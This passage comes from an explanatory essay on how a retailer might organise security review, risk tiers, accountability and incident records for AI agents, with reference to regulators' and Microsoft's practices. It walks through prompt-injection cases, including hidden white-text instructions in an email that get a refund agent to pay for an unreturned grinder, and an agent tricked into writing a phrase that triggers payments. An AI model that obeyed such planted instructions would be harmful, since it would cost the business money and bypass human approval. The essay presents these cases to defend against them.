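In the last row of the table, reviewers base their decisions on the tools' results. They find only 20% of the flaws in the riskiest releases, and 16.2 remain. Review then removes about 17% of the remaining harm instead of 52%, with the same number of reviews.

Suppose the shared tests cover poisoned emails but not delivery notes, and the refund agent scores 100%. A reviewer who reads the test report and asks a few questions about the emails will probably approve the agent without finding the delivery-note flaw. Because the reviewer checks only what the tests already covered, the review adds little beyond confidence in the agent.

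Reviewers may find a smaller share of flaws once tools are introduced, even if they never look at the test results, because the tools tend to remove the easy flaws first. Suppose there are 100 flaws, half of them easy to find and half hard. Reviewers find 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If the tools first remove 48 easy flaws and 22 hard ones, 28 of the remaining 30 are hard, and the same reviewers will find about 34% of them. A company that measured its reviewers before introducing the tools would therefore overestimate the share of remaining flaws they find afterwards.

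Access to a working copy and the live permission settings helps reviewers examine what the tests don't cover. Before opening the test report, they could list every place where a stranger's text can reach the model, so that a high score doesn't influence how hard they look. They can then use the report to see which attacks they needn't repeat.

The company can also measure the overlap by planting flaws. A security engineer could take copies of several agents, add ten flaws that the tests are known to miss, and see how many the reviewers find. If they find two, the company has learned that its reviews add little to its tests. Ten flaws give only a rough estimate, however. If reviewers found six, for example, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

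### How dangerous releases end up in a low tier

Teams sometimes understate the risk of their own products, in some cases to launch sooner but probably more often by mistake. For example, a team might report that an employee approves every refund when the employee actually approves 200 at a time with one click. If wrong answers put a quarter of the flawed high-risk releases in a lower tier, the reviewers in the portfolio example would remove about 39% of the remaining harm instead of 52%.

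Random checks can reveal this problem but don't solve it. Suppose 18 of the company's 360 lower-tier releases belong in the high tier, and a security engineer checks 36 of the 360 at random. The engineer has an 86% chance of finding at least one of the 18, but will find only about two on average. Software that compares every team's answers with its permission settings would find far more, at least where it can verify the answers. The engineer could then use the manual checks for questions software can't answer, such as whether employees read what they approve.

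Teams can make their agents safer by trying to avoid review. If refunds above $50 require a reviewer, some teams will cap their agents at $49, which reduces the risk as long as the payment system also stops an agent from paying several $49 refunds on one order. The retailer should try to write its rules so that the easiest way to avoid review is to remove the danger. Punishing every wrong answer would work less well, because teams would learn to keep quiet about mistakes they discovered later.

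Small changes can also add up. If a rule sends the refund agent back to a reviewer only when its cap rises by more than 25% in one step, a team could raise the $100 cap by 20% a month and reach almost $900 within a year without triggering a review. The software should instead compare each new version with the last one a reviewer approved, so the second 20% increase would trigger a review. The same applies to the number of emails the agent handles, because a fault that is tolerable in a trial with 50 customers may not be with 50,000.

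A new feature can also change the risk of a product that people already use. Microsoft 365 Copilot gained a memory feature that retains information about users between conversations, and Microsoft's *Principles and approach* describes how its team took the feature through a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft requires teams to identify capabilities and uses that need extra assessment, which should make it harder to treat a change like memory as a minor update.

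Combinations of products are the hardest to sort, because each product may belong in a low tier on its own. Suppose the retailer's drafting agent also writes a note in the order record, such as "customer reports cracked kettle, refund agreed". Another team's simple program pays a refund whenever an order record contains the words "refund agreed". The drafting agent can't pay anyone, and the payment program never reads a customer's email. But a stranger who gets the agent to write those two words will receive the money without any employee approving the payment. Together, the two products do what the high-tier refund agent does, but without the review that agent receives.

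Microsoft recognises this problem and argues that risk increasingly depends on how companies connect models, tools and permissions. It says one-off evaluations of individual models are less effective at revealing how these parts interact. The Cowork flaw is an example, since the action involved was dangerous only when combined with other features.

The retailer's reviewers can't examine every combination by hand. Even 40 applications form 780 pairs, and some dangerous combinations involve three or more applications. But if the central register lists what each application reads and writes, software can trace every route from a stranger's text to a payment. Any route without an employee's approval should go to a reviewer as if it were a single high-tier release. The reviewer could require the payment program to accept approvals only from an employee's account, which would close the route without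 changing the drafting agent. The method will miss connections that nobody registered, such as a spreadsheet that one team exports every night and another team's agent reads in the morning. Access logs can reveal some of these connections, so the security team should periodically compare the logs with the register.

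## Who answers when something goes wrong

Suppose the retailer's support agent has been live for three months when a customer emails to ask for a refund on a $90 coffee grinder but keeps the grinder. The email includes an instruction to record the grinder as returned, written in white text that a person wouldn't notice. The shared injection filter scores the email just below its threshold, and the shared tests never covered a faked return. The payment system accepts the refund because it is under the $100 limit and goes to the card that paid. The customer posts the trick online, 300 people copy it over a weekend, and the retailer loses $27,000.

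Several employees could have prevented this, and each can plausibly blame another. To determine what each was responsible for, the retailer has to distinguish five roles that companies often confuse.

### Five roles

- The builder answers for the agent's design and for repairing it. Here the developers let the model decide whether goods had come back, although the agent could have checked the warehouse's records.
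- The supplier of a control answers for whether it works as described. A filter that catches 90% of attacks will miss some, so one miss doesn't prove that its supplier did anything wrong. Loosening the filter without telling anyone would be different.
- The adviser answers for the quality of the advice, but not for whether anyone follows it.
- The approver answers for whether the decision to release was reasonable on the evidence available at the time.
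- The risk owner answers for the harm that remains. That person decides whether the agent keeps running and explains the $27,000 to the chief executive.

The retailer might fill these roles as follows:

| Role | Central review | Enabling function | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Product team | Product team | Product team |
| Supplier of the filter and tests | IT department | Security team | Security team's tools group |
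| Adviser | Reviewers, through their questions and conditions | Security engineers and the team's champion | Tools group and the team's champion |
| Approver | Security reviewer | Nobody outside the product team, whose manager decides | Security reviewer, because the agent is in the high tier |
| Risk owner | Head of customer service | Head of customer service | Head of customer service |

The bottom row is the same in every column because the head of customer service asked for the agent, benefits from it, and can switch it off. A security reviewer gains nothing when the agent answers emails faster, so a reviewer who also owned the risk would be safest rejecting almost everything.

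### The same refunds under each model

Under central review, the developers will probably point out that security approved the agent. Whether that excuses them depends on what they submitted. If they explained that the model decides about returns from the customer's email, the reviewer could have objected and should explain why that seemed acceptable. If they wrote only that the agent "verifies returns", they misled the reviewer, perhaps unintentionally. Either way, the developers have to repair the agent, and the IT department has to find out why the filter's score was so low.

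With an enabling function, the developers can argue that they used every tool the security team gave them. That may be true, but the security team couldn't be expected to know how the retailer handles returned grinders. The product manager chose to launch and answers for not asking whether the tests covered returns. The security team has to show that the filter performed as documented. It should also add the faked delivery note to the test library, since another agent may accept one too.

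The mixed model involves more people and gives them more ways to pass the blame. The reviewer relied partly on a test score from the tools group, and the reviewer and the tools group both work for the head of security, who will probably lead the investigation. The developers should have checked the warehouse's records, and it would be convenient for the head of security to conclude this. But that conclusion doesn't settle whether the filter's threshold was sensible or whether the reviewer should have looked beyond the test score.

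### Approval as a transfer of responsibility

Critics of approval gates argue that builders take less care once they know that someone else will check their work. If this effect is large enough, it can cancel out the benefit of review. In the earlier invented example, a product team overlooked 20% of serious faults and a reviewer cut that to 10%. Suppose the team now relies on the reviewer and overlooks 40%. If the reviewer still catches half of those, 20% of serious faults get past both, the same share as before the retailer paid for a reviewer.

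In general, let the team overlook a share a of faults when it works alone and a share b when it expects a review. If the reviewer overlooks a share r of the faults that the team missed, the gate reduces the number that reach customers only when

br < a

If a team misses 20% of problems on its own, a careful reviewer with r = 0.5 remains useful until that rate doubles to 40%, while a rushed reviewer with r = 0.8 stops being useful at 25%. A little complacency in the team can therefore cancel out the benefit of weak review more easily than that of careful review.

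There is little direct evidence of how complacent outside review makes developers. DORA found no link between formal outside approval and fewer failed changes, as we would expect if developers became complacent. But we would expect the same result if reviewers rarely found anything, and the survey measured delivery and failures, not whether developers felt responsible. DORA suggests another explanation, which is that review board members far removed from a change might not understand its implications.

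AWS's arrangement addresses the critics' concerns well, at least on paper. A central reviewer can block any launch there, but the product team remains accountable for security. The retailer could make the same division explicit by having the reviewer sign that the evidence meets the requirements and the head of customer service sign that the remaining risk is acceptable. Losses from bad refunds would come out of the customer service budget no matter who approved the agent. The retailer could also track how many serious faults reviewers find in each submission. If the number rose after central review began, teams might be leaving the checking to the reviewers, although the reviewers might also have become better at finding faults.

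### Advice that a manager can ignore

The opposite complaint is that an enabling function leaves nobody with the authority to block a launch. A security engineer might warn that an AI agent shouldn't make decisions about returns, and the product manager might launch it anyway because the holidays are a week away.

Research on security champions gives this complaint some support. Champions have no authority over their team's priorities, and those Sasse and colleagues studied also felt unsupported. Krieger's account of box-checking at Meta suggests that responsible-AI staff can face a similar problem. Five teams and one former director's recollections are a weak basis for choosing an organisation's structure, and they don't show how many dangerous releases went ahead because an adviser lacked authority.

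*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued in April 2026, describes more precisely what an adviser needs. It defines "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with the expertise to do it, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The support agent's champion may have the expertise but works for the manager whose launch is in question. A central security engineer is more independent but may lack the standing if the central team is purely an enabling function. The guidance draws on supervisors' experience and industry comments, so it is more informed opinion than a test of what works.

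Several people and systems can still stop a release when there is no approval gate. An automated check can block a change, the payment system can reject a refund, and the central team can withdraw the key that lets an agent use the gateway. The head of customer service can cancel the launch. A more accurate complaint is that nobody independent can refuse on a matter of judgement, because the head of customer service also wants the agent to go live.

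The retailer could fix that without reviewing every release by letting a security engineer pause any launch for two working days while a senior executive decides. Releases would go ahead by default, so there would be no queue, but a manager could no longer ignore the warning. The engineer would also need protection from a resentful manager. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for providers of the most advanced AI models, lists signs of a healthy risk culture. They include anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation by the company against people who give the authorities information about such risks. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy during the past year to cover concerns about AI.

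### The three lines model

Auditors have a standard way of dividing these responsibilities. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), their professional body, introduced it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and later dropped the last two words. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) presents the latest version, which it published on 8 July 2026. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, sets out what each line does:

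1. Management owns and manages risks, and designs and operates the controls.
2. Specialists provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge.
3. Internal audit gives independent assurance that the other arrangements work, and may offer advice.

People often describe the lines more simply as those who take risks, those who oversee them, and those who audit both. Marks, who writes about governance and risk, is glad that the new wording no longer has specialists "oversee" management. The change makes it easier to place an enabling function, which mainly provides expertise and support. The support agent's developers and the head of customer service belong to management, and a security reviewer is a specialist.

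The team that runs the shared filter is harder to classify, because the model gives managers the job of operating a control and specialists the job of judging whether the support agent uses it properly. Marks raises the same difficulty about information security in general, which seems to belong to both groups, and doubts that the model changes any decision a board or senior manager makes. At the retailer, it could change at least one decision. Once the security team recognises that it operates the filter as a manager would, letting the same people grade the filter becomes hard to defend.

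Internal audit can't solve the problem by taking over the approval gate. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) says that auditors may advise but must not take on management responsibility or decision-making authority. An auditor who had approved the support agent would later have to judge their own decision. The IIA allows the head of audit to take on specialist duties if the organisation adds safeguards for audit's independence, and a security team with two jobs needs safeguards for the same reason.

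### When a security team grades its own filter

Suppose the retailer's security team reports that its filter catches 95% of attacks. The team measured this on 500 recorded emails, many of which it had also used to adjust the filter. Outside testers then write 200 new attack emails, and the filter catches 140 of them, or 70%. The team reported its result honestly, but it had mostly tested the filter on attacks the filter was built to catch.

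The conflict can also affect how the team treats other people's products. A reviewer may be too lenient with an agent that uses the security team's gateway and too strict with one whose developers wrote a better filter themselves. After the grinder fraud, someone has to record the cause as a filter failure, a design failure or both. If the security team makes that decision, it may affect the team's own reputation and next year's budget.

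One remedy is to have the tools group and the reviewers report to different executives. The Commission's code has a similar rule that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. But the retailer's head of security could run both the filter and the reviews without breaking that rule, since neither is product development. To address this conflict, the retailer would have to move the reviewers, for instance to a chief risk officer. The reviewers would then see less of the engineers who know the filter's weak points. A company with three security staff can't divide them this way.

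Giving developers and reviewers separate managers doesn't guarantee a good review. The Federal Reserve lists misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a potential conflict of interest, but states that the quality of validation depends more on its rigour and effectiveness than on organisational structure.

Outside testing suits small companies better, because they can buy it a few days at a time. Microsoft also uses outside testers, even though it has a large red team. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that the red team is independent of product teams and manually tests high-risk systems, while product teams generally test the rest themselves and have the results checked before launch. The red team also created PyRIT, so it is less independent when judging whether PyRIT finds the right faults. In the year to mid-2026, Microsoft worked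 with ten outside firms with general experience of testing AI, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological weapons. Outside testers have an incentive to please whoever hires them, so the retailer's auditors, not its security team, should choose them.

Auditors can also check the process without repeating every review. Once a year, they might take 20 past releases and check whether the evidence supported each decision. They could ask for the 500 emails behind the 95% figure, and would find that the team had used many of them to adjust the filter.

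Some disagreements will remain, and the retailer should name in advance the executive who will settle them. The chief operating officer might be suitable, since that role is senior to both the head of security and the head of customer service. The executive should decide within two days and give written reasons. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides after hearing the safety advisers, which is quick but leaves the choice with someone who has a strong interest in launching. If the retailer's executive has sided with the product team in all of the last 15 disputes, the auditors should ask why.

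### What the rules required in late 2026

Many regulations require separation of duties. According to DORA, they commonly require someone other than the author to approve each change, so that no individual controls the whole process. DORA recommends meeting this requirement through peer review, with the comments and approvals stored in the team's development system. A colleague's approval can therefore be enough, and the requirement by itself doesn't oblige a company to have an approval board.

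European financial firms face a stricter rule under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (also called DORA, but unrelated to Google's research programme). Its governance provision, given in Advisera's *Article 6*, requires all but the smallest firms to assign oversight of technology risk to a control function with an appropriate level of independence. Firms must separate risk management, control and audit, using either the three lines model or another internal model.

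Detailed standards under that law, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), call for separating the functions that approve changes from those that request and implement them. The operative text, in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), requires mechanisms to keep these functions independent and applies to all changes to software and security settings. It doesn't mention peer review. A bank could argue that a teammate who took no part in a change acts as a separate function, but the argument looks weak if both people have the same manager and deadline. Review by another team would be safer, though the rule doesn't require a central board to do it.

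The retailer takes card payments, so it has to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. According to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed*, someone other than the author, with knowledge of secure coding, must review each change to software that a company writes or commissions, and management must approve the change before release. Peer review meets only the first of these requirements. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* adds that "management" can be a person with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. That person could still belong to the product team, so the standard doesn't necessarily create an approval gate in the sense used here. The rule applies when people review the code by hand, and WithPCI notes that companies may use automated reviews instead or combine the two.

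AI makes these rules harder to apply. If a developer asks a coding agent for a change and then approves the result, the change appears to have a separate author and reviewer, but only one person was involved. A cautious retailer would count the developer as the author and find another person to review the change. It would also treat the support agent's written instructions as code, since editing one sentence can change who gets a refund.

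The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers a much smaller group of companies. It is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter offers providers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and the retailer, which rents its model, isn't one of them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

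The chapter asks providers to allocate four responsibilities. A company can satisfy this part of the code, where appropriate to the risks of its models, by arranging them like this:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | The executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product, and the managers below them |
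| Support and monitoring | A different executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help where appropriate |

The people who build and sell the model keep ownership, as the retailer's head of customer service does. Approving a release isn't one of the four responsibilities, so naming a chief risk officer doesn't automatically give that person a veto. The code also requires boards and executives to ensure that each of these people has enough staff, money, information and computing power. A retailer that appoints champions could apply the same principle by giving them time for the role.

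US bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance because it is new and changing quickly. The guidance isn't enforceable, but it advises banks to use their existing risk practices to choose controls for such systems. KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators planned to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### Records for an investigator

On the Monday after the grinder fraud, an investigator wants to know what the agent did, why the filter missed the emails, and who decided that the risk was acceptable. Each organisational model tends to leave the investigator with enough records to answer only some of these questions.

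| Question | Central review | Enabling function |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepted the risk, and why? | A signed decision with its conditions | Perhaps nothing, unless the risk owner has to write it down |
| Did anyone object? | The reviewer's comments | Perhaps a chat message |
| Which version was running? | The version that the reviewer saw, which may be months old | The build history, with test results for every version |
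| What happened to each email? | Nothing, unless the reviewer made logging a condition | Filter scores, model version and refund requests |

A mixed model can produce both sets of records, but they are much more useful if they are linked. The retailer could link them by storing the approval's reference number with every build and log entry. The investigator could then start from one refund, find the version that issued it, and check whether anyone had approved that version. Microsoft keeps its risk assessments in central tools and is extending those tools so that product, governance and leadership teams can follow a risk from assessment through testing to incidents.

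The EU's financial standards list what a firm should document for each change, including its purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome, and how to reverse it. Firms must also document and reassess emergency changes afterwards. This requirement would help if the retailer had rushed in a replacement model the week before the fraud.

For serious incidents, the Commission's code asks providers to report the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and a root cause analysis that covers the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The drafters warn that this information is often scattered and may have been overwritten or lost by the time a company notices the incident. Companies therefore have to start collecting it beforehand. Providers keep incident records for at least five years, and descriptions of the model,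 its tests and its safety measures for at least ten years after it goes on the market.

The retailer's logs contain customers' emails, which it shouldn't keep for years without a good reason. It could delete the text of ordinary emails after 90 days but keep the filter scores, versions and refund decisions for longer, along with the full text of anything connected to an incident. A 30-day limit would be risky. If the first customer had tried the trick six weeks before posting it, the investigator would see the weekend's 300 refunds but not how the fraud began.

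The code also calls for any patterns in near misses that seem connected to an incident. The retailer's logs might show that the agent refused the white-text trick 11 times before it first worked. The tools group is best placed to look for such patterns because it sees the traffic from every application, but it will do so only if the retailer makes this part of someone's job.
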